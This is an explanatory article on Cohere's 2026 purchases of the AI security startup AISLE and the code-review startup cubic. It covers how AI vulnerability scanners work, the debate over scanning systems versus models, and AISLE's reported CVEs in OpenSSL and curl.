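# Cohere's acquisitions of AISLE and cubic

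## The two deals and the companies involved

Cohere is a Canadian artificial intelligence company that sells language models, and software built on them, to businesses and governments. On 13 November 2026, it announced that it had completed its purchase of AISLE, a startup whose AI searches software for unknown security flaws and helps fix them. In the same announcement, Cohere welcomed the team behind cubic, a much smaller startup whose AI reviews programmers' code. Cohere presented both as additions to its "sovereign" AI platform, meaning one that lets customers keep control of their data, infrastructure and operations.

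### From letter of intent to completion

On Thursday 15 October 2026, Cohere and AISLE announced a letter of intent for Cohere to buy AISLE. A letter of intent states that companies plan a deal they have not yet completed. Cohere did not give a price, structure or expected closing date, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* (2026), a report by the Canadian Press news agency. Cohere did name the jobs that AISLE's three founders would take, the main one being to lead a new security division, Cohere Cyber.

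The talks seem to have grown out of ordinary customer work. Ondřej Vlček, AISLE's chief executive, wrote on LinkedIn that he first dealt with Cohere while working with a customer, and that the two teams gradually found their technologies complemented each other. Brejlová relayed the post in *Ondřej Vlček znovu oficiálně ve světové kybernetické lize*, an article on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, but did not name the customer.

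Vlček also announced the completion on LinkedIn, and Brejlová reported it for Lupa.cz in *Kanadský globální hráč dokončil akvizici českého startupu Aisle*. Cohere announced it on 13 November, so the purchase took about four weeks from letter of intent to completion.

The cubic deal had no such public run-up. *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (Scott, 2026), a report on the Canadian technology site BetaKit, described the 13 November post as apparently the first sign of it. Cohere spoke of completing an "acquisition" of AISLE and of "welcoming the team" behind cubic. But it also counted cubic among the four mergers and acquisitions it had completed during the year, so by its own account it bought the company rather than just hiring engineers from it.

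Cohere disclosed no financial terms for either deal. The closest indication of a price is in *Nechtěli jsme to hned prodat, ale tahle šance se neopakuje* (Mareš, 2026), an interview with Vlček in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny. Mareš called the AISLE sale "miliardová" (in the billions) but gave no figure or currency. In a Czech newspaper the word most naturally refers to crowns, and a billion crowns is roughly 50 million US dollars. Mareš also recalled that Vlček had once had no doubt that AISLE would become a unicorn, a startup worth at least a billion dollars, and wrote that things had turned out otherwise. That fits a price in crowns better than one in dollars, although Mareš may have meant only that AISLE lost its independence early.

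Vlček told Mareš that he did not quite regard the sale as an exit, in which founders cash out of a company, because he was staying on and could now do the same work at a larger scale. According to the interview's headline, the founders had not wanted to sell straight away, but the chance would not come again.

### Cohere

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in 2019, with headquarters in Toronto, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm that advised the company on an earlier purchase that year. Soltys (2026) reported in September that Berlin would become a second headquarters under Cohere's agreement to combine with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. This explains why some Czech coverage calls Cohere a Canadian-German group. Scott put Cohere's workforce at more than 800 at the time of the November announcement.

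Cohere aims most of its products at organisations rather than the general public. Its models include Command, which generates text, and two families used for search. Embed turns documents into lists of numbers so that a computer can match them by meaning, and Rerank sorts search results by relevance. North, a platform that runs on top of the models, lets a company's staff set up AI agents, which are programs that use a model and other software to carry out tasks with several steps. Cohere offers to install its products on-premises (on the customer's own machines) or in a closed-off section of a commercial cloud. Its target customers include banks, public bodies, telecommunications companies, energy suppliers and hospitals. TD Bank and the telecommunications company Bell both announced agreements with Cohere in 2026.

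### AISLE

Cohere says AISLE was founded in 2024, while the Canadian Press report says it started in 2025. Brejlová's account reconciles the two dates, since the company worked in secret for about a year before launching publicly in 2025. The launch announcement, AISLE (2025), is dated 16 October 2025, one day short of a year before the letter of intent with Cohere.

Reports also differ on where AISLE is based. *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle* (McLauchlan, 2026) placed its headquarters and an engineering hub in Prague. The Canadian Press described the company as split between San Francisco and Prague, and AISLE's launch announcement carried both cities in its dateline. The Czech news agency ČTK called AISLE an American startup in a dispatch that Hospodářské noviny published as *Nové angažmá Ondřeje Vlčka* (2026). None of these reports gives AISLE's legal seat. The Prague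 premises are to become Cohere's Prague office, and Cohere says it will invest there for the long term.

AISLE had about 50 full-time employees when it agreed to the sale. A company spokesperson told BetaKit that all of them would join Cohere, but Brejlová wrote that most would.

At its launch AISLE described its product as a "cyber reasoning system", meaning software that finds security flaws, works out which ones matter and prepares repairs with little human direction. People still review the repairs and approve their deployment. In June 2026 the company added Snapshot, a version for customers who cannot send their source code to an outside AI service. Salivio (2026) reported in *AISLE launches Snapshot for secure private cloud use* that Snapshot can run on-premises and on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks. So some months before the two companies announced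 a deal, AISLE was already selling to the kind of customer Cohere seeks.

The launch announcement also named several angel investors, people who put their own money into young companies. They included Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google, and Thomas Wolf, chief scientist at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Their backing suggests that the founders were well regarded in the field, and it came before AISLE had much of a public record.

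### The founders of AISLE

Two of the three founders come from the security industry and had worked at the same company. Vlček was chief executive of Avast, the Czech antivirus company, and president of Gen Digital, the American group formed when NortonLifeLock bought Avast in 2022. AISLE says he has worked in security for more than two decades.

Jaya Baloo was AISLE's chief operating officer. She has also been chief information security officer, the executive responsible for the security of an organisation's own systems, at the Dutch telecommunications operator KPN, the American security firm Rapid7 and Avast. She has spent most of her career dealing with the problem AISLE set out to solve, because security officers must get large numbers of known flaws repaired across thousands of machines.

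Before AISLE, Stanislav Fort held research posts at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Stability AI. He began at AISLE as chief scientist and by the time of the sale was also its chief technology officer.

### cubic

Of the two startups, cubic is the smaller and younger. Y Combinator's recruitment page *Jobs at cubic* lists the company as founded in 2025 and based in London, with a team of three. Y Combinator, an American startup accelerator that invests in very young companies and trains them in batches over a few months, backed cubic and included it in a 2025 batch. The page is undated, so the team may have grown before the sale, but it advertises for a "founding" engineer and offers up to one per cent of the company's shares, terms typical of a very new firm.

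Paul Sanglé-Ferrière is cubic's founder and chief executive. An earlier launch post on Product Hunt, a site where startups present new products, lists two founders, Paul and Allis, and gives the product's former name as mrge. According to Anthropic's *cubic ships code 60x faster with Claude*, a customer story promoting its own models, the founders are former engineers at Instagram and Meta, and the product uses Claude.

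cubic had a fair number of users for so small a team. Tan's *cubic 2.0*, the launch post for its second version, claims more than 100 organisations as users, including the scheduling company Cal.com, the automation company n8n and some projects of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. This is the company's own count and does not separate paying customers from teams that used the product for free.

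### How a security flaw becomes public

Most of the claims about AISLE are counts. Cohere credits it with finding more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in over 100 codebases during its first year in public. Such a number is easier to judge if you know what is being counted and who decides which finds qualify.

Every large program contains mistakes. Most are ordinary bugs, such as freezing or printing a date in the wrong format. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to breach the software's security, for instance to read other people's data or take over the machine. Deciding whether a flaw could be used this way is often a matter of judgement.

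Suppose a few volunteers maintain Photofold, an invented program that websites use to shrink the photos their visitors upload. Each photo file begins with numbers that give the picture's size. Photofold reads these numbers, reserves that much memory and copies the picture into it without checking that the stated size is correct. If the picture is larger than its stated size, the copy runs past the end of the reserved memory and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. An attacker who builds such a file carefully enough may be able to place instructions there and make the website's server run them.

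The mistake has been in the code for nine years, and none of the volunteers knows about it. When somebody finds it, it is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's makers did not know about when it was found, and so have had zero days to fix. Some people use the word only for flaws that attackers are already using. AISLE's launch announcement uses it in both senses. In one place AISLE offers to identify "zero-day" vulnerabilities, and in another to deal with vulnerabilities before they become zero-days in criminal hands. Cohere uses the term in the first sense for the vulnerabilities AISLE found, so it does not mean that anyone had attacked the software through them.

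The finder, either a person or a company running an AI system, writes privately to Photofold's maintainers. Maintainers are responsible for a software project and decide whether a reported flaw is real and which fixes to accept. A good report explains the mistake and includes a sample photograph that triggers it. The finder normally keeps quiet until a fix is ready or an agreed deadline passes, often 90 days, because early publicity would reveal the flaw to attackers.

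One of the maintainers opens the sample file, watches the program crash and traces the cause. She could still reasonably call it an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability if, for example, the overrun happened only after the server's owner had edited a settings file, since anyone who can edit that file already controls the server. But here any visitor can upload the photograph, so she accepts the report.

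She then rates the severity, or how much harm the vulnerability could do, as low, medium, high or critical. A flaw that lets strangers run code on a web server usually counts as high or critical. CVSS, a common scoring scheme, gives a score from 0 to 10 based on factors such as whether an attacker can act over the internet and whether he needs a password. Many projects rely on their own judgement instead, and ratings from different projects are not always comparable.

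The vulnerability also receives a CVE, a public identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, made up of a year and a serial number, so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. The CVE programme authorises organisations to assign these identifiers, many of them software makers and some of them security companies. Brejlová reports that AISLE itself recently gained this status. A CVE alone therefore does not show that the maintainers agreed with the finder. Cohere says the software's maintainers independently review AISLE's finds, and any reader can confirm this where a project publishes the CVE in its own release notes.

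Finally, the maintainers write a fix, test it privately and release it in a new version of Photofold, with a notice that describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and usually credits the finder. The fix protects nobody until the websites install it. In the meantime, attackers can compare the old code with the new to see exactly where the flaw is.

The public record of this process is one CVE, which leaves out the reports that failed. A scanning system is the software around an AI model that selects code, runs the model on it and writes up the findings. If such a system had sent the Photofold team 40 reports and the team had accepted ten as vulnerabilities, the system's confirmation rate would be 25 per cent. The catalogue would list the ten CVEs but not the other 30 reports or the evenings the volunteers spent on them.

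A reviewer could have spared them most of this work nine years earlier, when the faulty lines entered Photofold as a pull request, a proposed change that a programmer submits for review before anyone merges it into the code. If someone had noticed the missing check then, one comment and one extra line would have fixed it, and nobody would have had to keep the flaw secret or rush to install a new version. Products like cubic's work at that stage, whereas AISLE became known for its work on code that people had already been running for years.

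## How AISLE's system finds, checks and fixes vulnerabilities

AISLE's founders originally planned to speed up the repair of vulnerabilities rather than find them, Baloo said in *Finding difficult vulnerabilities with Jaya Baloo from AISLE*, a podcast interview (Bressers, 2026). Once a company learns of a flaw, its staff must check that it is real, decide how to fix it and make sure the fix breaks nothing else. The founders thought AI could shorten all of this. Fort wanted to build a new scanner, a program that searches code for flaws, but Baloo objected that security officers already had more findings than they could deal with. He built one anyway, and by her account it found flaws that everybody else was missing.

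### The steps AISLE has described

In the LessWrong forum essay *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, Fort (2026) listed the system's stages as scanning, analysis, triage, exploit construction, patch generation and patch verification. Triage means sorting real findings from mistaken ones, an exploit is a working attack on a vulnerability, and a patch is a fix. AISLE has explained what each stage is for but has said little about how most of them work.

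Companies can connect their code repositories to AISLE's cloud service or run AISLE's software on their own machines. Programmers on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, can mention AISLE's account in a pull request. According to AISLE's product page *Ship with Confidence*, the findings then appear as review comments within minutes, or go to a private dashboard if the team prefers. AISLE also examines open-source software on its own initiative, and its staff choose those projects.

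The system then has to decide where to look. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, an April 2026 post, Fort described this step as searching a codebase, often of hundreds of thousands of files, for functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) worth examining. AISLE has not disclosed how its commercial system chooses these functions or which models do the analysis, although The Next Web reported that it matches models to tasks instead of using the largest for everything.

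AISLE says it checks findings by having several AI agents examine the same code independently, trace how data moves through it and "argue" over each finding before the customer sees it. In *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code*, Vlček called this filter "the sieve" and said its false positive rate, the share of reports that turn out to be wrong, was below 5 per cent. He did not explain what the sieve consists of or what code the figure is based on.

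A second figure is hard to reconcile with that one. AISLE's *Find Your Vulnerabilities Before Mythos-Armed Attackers Do*, the sales page for Snapshot, advertises a "91% true positive rate". If this means the share of reports that are right, then 9 per cent are wrong. In statistics, the phrase means the share of existing flaws that a test catches, in which case the two figures could both be true. To measure that share, AISLE would have needed test code with known flaws, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in ordinary software. AISLE doesn't name any such test code.

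A system can also have a low false positive rate even if few of its reports concern vulnerabilities, because a correct report of an ordinary bug is not a false positive. In August 2026, according to AISLE, the maintainers of the data-transfer program curl rejected only one of its 29 reports, but most of the others were about ordinary bugs.

The customer receives the findings that pass the filter, ranked by "business impact". AISLE gives no formula for this ranking, but it presumably depends on what the customer uses the software for, which an outside maintainer rating severity cannot know.

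AISLE says in its listing on the marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that its agents then write a fix, run tests and submit a pull request, which a person reviews. The system also tests fixes in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad change can do no harm. The podcast Daily Security Review said the system checks its repairs in a "software-stack twin", a continuously updated copy of the customer's software.

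In January 2026, maintainers of the encryption library OpenSSL fixed 12 vulnerabilities that AISLE had reported, and Fort says that five of the fixes used patches his system had proposed. AISLE (2026) reported in June that curl's maintainers had used its patches for three of six vulnerabilities. Acceptance by two demanding projects is some outside evidence of the patches' quality, but the final fixes for the other 10 of these 18 vulnerabilities came from elsewhere.

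AISLE is less clear about whether its system builds exploits. The January list of stages included building them "if needed and possible". In June, Fort wrote in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE does not chain vulnerabilities into working exploits. In October, AISLE announced "proof of exploitability" as a new feature. The three statements are compatible if the system only shows that a single flaw can be triggered, without combining several into an attack.

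People take part at several points in what AISLE calls an autonomous system. Fort wrote in January that staff choose the targets and oversee and improve the system, but do not search for vulnerabilities themselves. For prominent projects they also check the reports and fixes by hand, which he said "only rarely changes anything". Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, gave the staff more credit when he praised AISLE's findings as "backed up by a team of skilled humans". AISLE has not published how many findings its staff discard or how long they spend on each. Its record with prominent projects therefore reflects the work of both the software and the staff, and a customer running the software alone might see more mistakes.

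At least one expert who receives the reports cannot tell what sets the system apart. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux operating system: "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow..."

### Nano-analyzer, a scanner anyone can read

In April 2026 AISLE published the code of Nano-analyzer, a much simpler scanning system. It is a research prototype, so it shows how such a system can work but not how the commercial one does. *System Over Model*, Fort's post introducing the tool, describes it as a single file of roughly 1,700 lines. Nano-analyzer sends every file of a codebase through three stages, each using an ordinary language model. The default is gpt-5.4-nano, then the smallest and cheapest model OpenAI sold.

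Suppose someone runs it on Photofold, the invented photo-shrinking program, and it reaches the file that reads uploaded pictures. A model first writes a short security briefing on the file. The briefing might note that the pictures come from strangers and that the program reserves memory based on the size listed in each picture.

The scanner then calls the model again with the code, the briefing, examples of common mistakes, and instructions to look for vulnerabilities function by function. If this works, the model reports that a picture larger than its stated size will overflow the reserved memory.

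In the last step, triage, the model is told to act as a sceptical reviewer and tries to refute the finding. It can search the whole codebase for a word or phrase, for example to look for a size check in another file. By default there are five rounds, and each reviewer sees the earlier arguments and is told to bring new evidence. A final call to the model, the "arbiter", reads all the rounds and rules the finding valid or invalid. AISLE's *Nano-analyzer* documentation defines the confidence score as the share of rounds in which the reviewer accepted the finding, so four out of five gives 80 per cent. The reviewers are copies of one model reading each other's arguments and may all make the same mistake, so a score of 80 per cent does not mean the finding has an 80 per cent chance of being right.

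Nano-analyzer scans every file, which is affordable because the model is cheap. Fort contrasted this with Anthropic's published method, in which a model first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, then starts with the most promising. Each file takes about a minute, so a laptop scanning 100 files at once can get through a thousand in ten minutes.

This simple design limits what the scanner can do. It examines each file separately, so it will probably miss a flaw that arises from the way two files interact. Its instructions focus on memory mistakes in C and C++, the languages most operating systems are written in. AISLE warns that the scanner can miss faulty logic, broken login checks, cryptographic errors and race conditions (mistakes that appear only when two operations happen in the wrong order). The scanner doesn't run the code it examines or write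 fixes.

Fort also had to write a lot of code to read the small model's answers, because the model could not reliably produce a correctly formatted list, even though it could spot an operating system overflow that people had overlooked for two decades.

### Static analysis, fuzzing and Snapshot

Programmers had automatic ways to look for vulnerabilities long before language models. Static analysis applies fixed rules to source code without running it. One rule might flag any place where a program copies data without first checking a length that comes from outside, which would catch the Photofold mistake. *Managing LLM Code Security at Scale with Hybrid SAST*, from Veracode, which sells such tools, says their main advantage is that they check every line against every applicable rule and give the same result each time. (SAST stands for static application security testing.) Static analysis tools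 suit well-understood mistakes such as SQL injection, in which a website lets text typed by a visitor become part of a database command.

Static analysis tends to miss mistakes that nobody has written a rule for. Broader rules catch more, but produce so many false alarms that programmers stop reading them. Vlček cites a 2022 study by Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner in which static tools missed between 47 and 80 per cent of real vulnerabilities, although they scored close to 95 per cent on artificial test code.

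He also cites *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test built from 95 published vulnerabilities that AISLE had found. The best static tool, Snyk Code, found 12.1 per cent of them. The best language model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 68 per cent over four runs, working inside a simple scanner modelled on Nano-analyzer. Vlček attributes the test to "researchers", but its corresponding author works at AISLE. The choice of vulnerabilities also puts static tools at a disadvantage. An AI system had found all 95, and some come from projects such as curl, whose maintainers already use static analysis and would have fixed whatever it could detect. The test also specified which files each tool should examine. It is reasonable evidence that language models find many flaws that static tools miss, but it cannot show how often the reverse happens.

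Fuzzing runs a program repeatedly on random or slightly altered inputs and watches for failures. For Photofold, a fuzzer would take a normal photograph, change a few bytes, submit the result and repeat this millions of times. Eventually one of these changes would make the file's stated size wrong. Engineers usually build the program with a sanitizer, an added check that stops the program as soon as it touches memory it should not, because many such errors would otherwise go unnoticed. The method's great strength is that each crash comes with an input that reproduces it, which shows that the mistake is real.

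Fuzzing misses mistakes that do not cause a crash or set off a sanitizer. For example, a program may show one customer's bill to another without crashing. Fuzzing also misses code that the random inputs never reach, such as code that runs only with an unusual setting. Someone also has to write a harness, a small program that passes the inputs to the right part of the code, and collect seeds, the sample inputs from which the fuzzer starts.

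Snapshot, AISLE's version for customers who cannot send out their code, uses a model for much of this preparation. The model works out how an attacker might approach the software, picks the parts to test, and generates a harness and seeds for each part. Standard fuzzing programs, libFuzzer or AFL, then test code built with sanitizers, and the system triages the crashes. Snapshot also has models read the source code directly. The combination makes sense because a model can suggest where a memory error might be and a crash can confirm it. If a mistake causes no crash, though, the customer still depends on the model's judgement.

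AISLE sells Snapshot as a one-time audit for a fixed fee and removes the software afterwards. The company says Snapshot processes at least a million lines of code an hour. Snapshot only finds and ranks flaws, while AISLE's main product repairs them.

Language models can give different answers from one run to the next, so *HoF-Bench* counted results over several runs. Vlček acknowledges that AI systems have so far reported few cases of certain coding mistakes, such as absolute path traversal, where a program lets an outsider name any file on the machine and then opens it. He adds that static tools rarely report many of these mistakes either.

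### A cookie flaw in curl

One of the flaws AISLE reported to the curl project in August 2026 involved cookies and caused no crash. Programs all over the internet use curl to fetch and send data, often through libcurl, the same code packaged for use inside other software.

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website gives to a visiting program, which sends it back on later visits. Websites use cookies to recognise people who have logged in, so a stranger who obtains one can sometimes pose as its owner. A site can specify whether its cookie goes back only to the exact address that set it or to every address under a shared domain. For instance, shop.example.com can set a cookie for everything under example.com.

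This would be dangerous for a domain like co.uk, under which many unrelated organisations have their addresses. Nothing in the spelling of co.uk distinguishes it from example.com, so browsers consult the Public Suffix List, a catalogue of domains under which unrelated parties can register names. curl can do so too. If a site asks for a cookie that would cover a whole listed domain, the program should refuse it, unless the site is the listed domain itself. For example, if co.uk sets a cookie for co.uk, the program should keep it but send it back only to co.uk.

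According to curl's official advisory, *CVE-2026-82209* (2026), the program correctly accepted the cookie in this exception but then mistakenly stored it as valid for every address under the domain.

For example, a web host at pages.example might give each customer an address such as anna.pages.example. The customers are unrelated, so the host has put pages.example on the list. A program that uses curl logs in at pages.example and receives a cookie. When the program later fetches a page from a customer's site, curl sends that customer the login cookie.

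The maintainers rated the severity as low. An attacker could not plant such a cookie, so an attack required the site at the listed domain to issue one itself and the same program to then contact an address the attacker controlled. curl's *CVE-2026-8924* (2026) describes a related flaw, fixed in June 2026, that let a malicious server get round the list and set a cookie that curl would then send to unrelated sites.

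AISLE reported the August flaw on the 26th, and curl released the fix, written by Stenberg, on 2 September. The advisory identifies versions 7.46.0 to 8.21.0 as affected. In it, Stenberg noted that the behaviour was as old as curl's support for cookies, but he counted from the version that introduced the list because curl wasn't supposed to get this right before then.

Curl does not crash or cause a memory error when it sends a cookie to the wrong site, so a fuzzer with a sanitizer would not detect the flaw. A static tool would need a rule about this particular exception. The curl project continuously runs several static tools and Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz, but the flaw remained. Noticing it requires knowing what the code ought to do and seeing that it does something else. Language models could plausibly do this because they learn from large amounts of technical writing, but Fort's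 post on the August findings does not explain how AISLE's system found the flaw.

### The "System over Model" argument

AISLE argues that results like these depend more on the scanning system than on the model inside it. Fort made this argument in April 2026 in response to Anthropic. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would give only to selected organisations, and reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days in widely used software. Fort disputed the impression that such work needs a restricted model from one company, though he did not dispute the findings.

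In his first post, Fort tested whether small, cheap models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Many of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters. One flaw was in the file-sharing code of FreeBSD, a free operating system. The code copied login data from the network into a 128-byte space without checking that it would fit, much as Photofold did with its pictures. Fort gave eight models the faulty function and some background on where its data came from. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments) to run.

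Another flaw, in the related system OpenBSD, was much harder to spot because it depended on very large numbers wrapping round to negative ones. Fort graded the same eight models from A+ to F on it. GPT-OSS-120b, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20b, worked out the complete chain of errors and suggested essentially the correct fix. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw critical, missed this one and described the code as "robust".

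Fort also gave more than 25 models a short piece of Java code that looks open to SQL injection but is safe, because the program discards the visitor's text without using it. GPT-OSS-20b correctly identified the code as safe, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Fort's full table does not really support his description of the results as close to "inverse scaling", in which small models beat large ones, since OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 passed while several small models failed. The table does support his more modest description of ability as "jagged", meaning that a model's size or its success on one task poorly predicts how it will do on another.

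The models were shown where to look, which is the main objection to the experiment. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to looking for a needle next to a single straw instead of in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, added that the models received hints about the kind of mistake to look for. In his own caveats, Fort gives "consider wraparound behavior" as an example of such a hint and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

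After a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort ran six models three times each on both the faulty and repaired versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A model that flags all suspicious-looking code will find every flaw, but it will report too many false positives to be useful on a large codebase.

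Fort replied that a good scanning system narrows the search anyway, selecting each function and gathering the background before a model examines it. This is a fair description of how such systems work, but it assumes that a cheap system can narrow the search well. He also responded by building Nano-analyzer and running it on whole codebases without hints about where to look.

He first tested Nano-analyzer on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw. Three of the models were also in the earlier test, so comparing their results shows what changed when they read a whole file with Nano-analyzer's triage. Each entry gives the number of correct answers in three runs.

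| Model | Function only: found the flaw | Function only: passed the repaired code | Whole file: found the flaw | Whole file: passed the repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With GPT-OSS-20b, the false alarms disappeared but the system missed the flaw once, as Fort's argument predicts. Qwen3 32B just got worse at finding the flaw. Three runs per entry are too few to be conclusive, but the system clearly did not help every model equally.

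Fort then ran Nano-analyzer with gpt-5.4-nano on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, and the scan took ten hours. Hundreds of findings remained after triage, many of them wrong. Fort examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from more capable coding assistants. Several were real bugs that nobody had reported. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team began investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. The model costs for this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the tests were under 100 dollars in total.

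This answers part of the objection, because a cheap model found new bugs without anyone pointing it to the right file. But when Fort published, FreeBSD had not yet decided whether the most serious one was a vulnerability. He also argued that a full scan would have caught Anthropic's showcase flaw, since the scanner treats every file alike. The flaw would then have been one of hundreds of surviving findings, and he did not say whether it would have ranked high enough for a person to review.

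Fort also tested Nano-analyzer on 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had found earlier. It reliably detected only "a handful", and he expected it to miss most of AISLE's more complex discoveries. The large gap between Nano-analyzer and AISLE's commercial system could be due to the software, the staff or better models. Fort says AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and that its best results came from other companies' models. Outsiders cannot separate these contributions without knowing which models found which vulnerabilities.

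**What others have found.** A researcher known as clearbluejar ran Nano-analyzer with models on a local machine. The models found the FreeBSD flaw, though not on the first attempt, and the results also included 30 false positives. Adding a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the code cut the false positives to five and kept the real flaw. Niels Provos reported in *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, that he had reproduced Mythos findings and discovered new zero-days with his own scanning system. He used commercial Claude models and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, and like Fort he credited the system. The multi-model study *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) also concluded that smaller models can produce valuable findings if they have the right tools and context. It used a codebase whose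 vulnerabilities were not yet public, so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

Other results show that the model still matters a good deal. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that in a separate replication by Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

*VulnGym* (2026) compares models and systems more directly. It ran three models in each of three general-purpose coding systems, on hard cases that required searching a whole codebase. On one detection measure, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 9.7 per cent in Claude Code and 22.6 per cent in OpenHands. Changing the model in OpenHands to GLM-5.2 made a larger difference, lowering the score to 6.5 per cent. The percentages fit a set of 31 cases, so the scores probably represent three, seven and two detections, too few for the exact gaps to mean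 much. The results give no reason to think the system matters more than the model, and even the best combination missed more than three quarters of the cases.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare takes a practical position between the two. It builds its own scanning system so that it can replace the model at any time, and runs it with whichever leading model is currently best for the job. When it runs different models on the same code, each finds a different share of the bugs.

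## AISLE's results in curl, OpenSSL and Linux

Cohere's figure of more than 500 vulnerabilities in over 100 codebases fits the running count on AISLE's website. In the first days of January 2026, AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* put the total at over 100 CVEs in more than 30 projects. AISLE listed 261 CVEs in 67 projects in early July and 381 in 105 projects by early September. AISLE now publishes a monthly list, which adds 87 for October and 142 for November and takes the total past 600.

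*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 18 November that the year's total had passed 100,000. Around 500 of AISLE's CVEs date from 2026, so the company found roughly one in 200. That is a small share of the total, but a lot for a company of about 50 people.

AISLE's CVEs are also unevenly distributed. FFmpeg, a widely used library for handling video and audio, accounts for 125 of the 142 CVEs in November. The list includes software that much of the internet depends on, such as OpenSSH and glibc, and much smaller projects such as phpMyFAQ, a program for publishing answers to common questions. It doesn't include the number of reports AISLE sent, so outsiders can't calculate a confirmation rate for most projects. OpenSSL and curl can be examined more closely because both have published information about severity, and curl has also published information about rejected reports.

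### All 12 vulnerabilities in an OpenSSL release

On 27 January 2026 the OpenSSL project fixed 12 vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE had reported. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) rated one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low.

The high-severity flaw was an overflow like the one in Photofold. Some encrypted messages, including a type of encrypted email, carry a short starting value that the recipient's software needs to decrypt them. An attacker could send a message with an oversized value and crash the program, or possibly run code on the machine. OpenSSL copied the value into memory before it checked who had sent the message, so the attacker needed no valid key.

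The moderate flaw was another overflow, in the code that reads a type of file used to store private keys. It might also have let an attacker run code, but programs rarely accept such files from strangers, so OpenSSL rated it lower. Most of the ten low-rated flaws could at worst crash a program or slow it down. One exception was in a command for signing files. With certain signing methods, it signed only the first 16 megabytes of a file but still reported success. Someone could then alter the rest undetected if the recipient checked the signature with the same command.

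One organisation rarely reports every vulnerability in a release of such heavily examined software. TechRadar reported that some of the flaws had been there since 1998. Fort reported the moderate flaw on 11 September 2025, but a Metadust researcher called Hamza reported it independently on 14 October, so OpenSSL would have learned of it about a month later without AISLE. The advisory lists only accepted reports, so it doesn't show what share of reports were confirmed.

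### curl before August 2026

The curl project is more informative because it normally publishes vulnerability reports after handling them, including those it rejects. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explained that a reported problem is "just a bug" if its security risk is below low severity. The maintainers still fix it but don't give it a CVE.

AISLE began reporting flaws to curl in 2025, under the pseudonym "Giant Anteater". It received five CVEs for that work, including three of the six in version 8.18.0. AISLE counts those five CVEs and 24 pull requests as "29 valid findings" in 2025. These are separate from the 29 reports it filed in August 2026. The curl project started using AISLE in February 2026.

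Curl's next scan used Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to the model through the Linux Foundation, and Stenberg accepted. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, he never received access, so someone who already had it scanned curl for him and sent a report on 6 May. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, at low severity, and judged another to be an ordinary bug. The other three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, nearly all of them real.

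Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos "was primarily marketing", but wrote in the same post that AI tools find flaws significantly better than any traditional code analyser. His result is a poor basis for ranking Mythos below AISLE, because Mythos scanned curl after other AI tools had already found many of its bugs. Over the previous eight to ten months, AISLE, its rival Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had together prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl. Stenberg pointed out that the first tools had more and easier bugs to find.

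Version 8.21.0 of curl, released on 24 June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most in any curl release at that time. Stenberg listed four as medium severity and 14 as low. AISLE found six of the 18, one medium and five low. By AISLE's own tally, the next most successful organisation using AI found three, while researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each.

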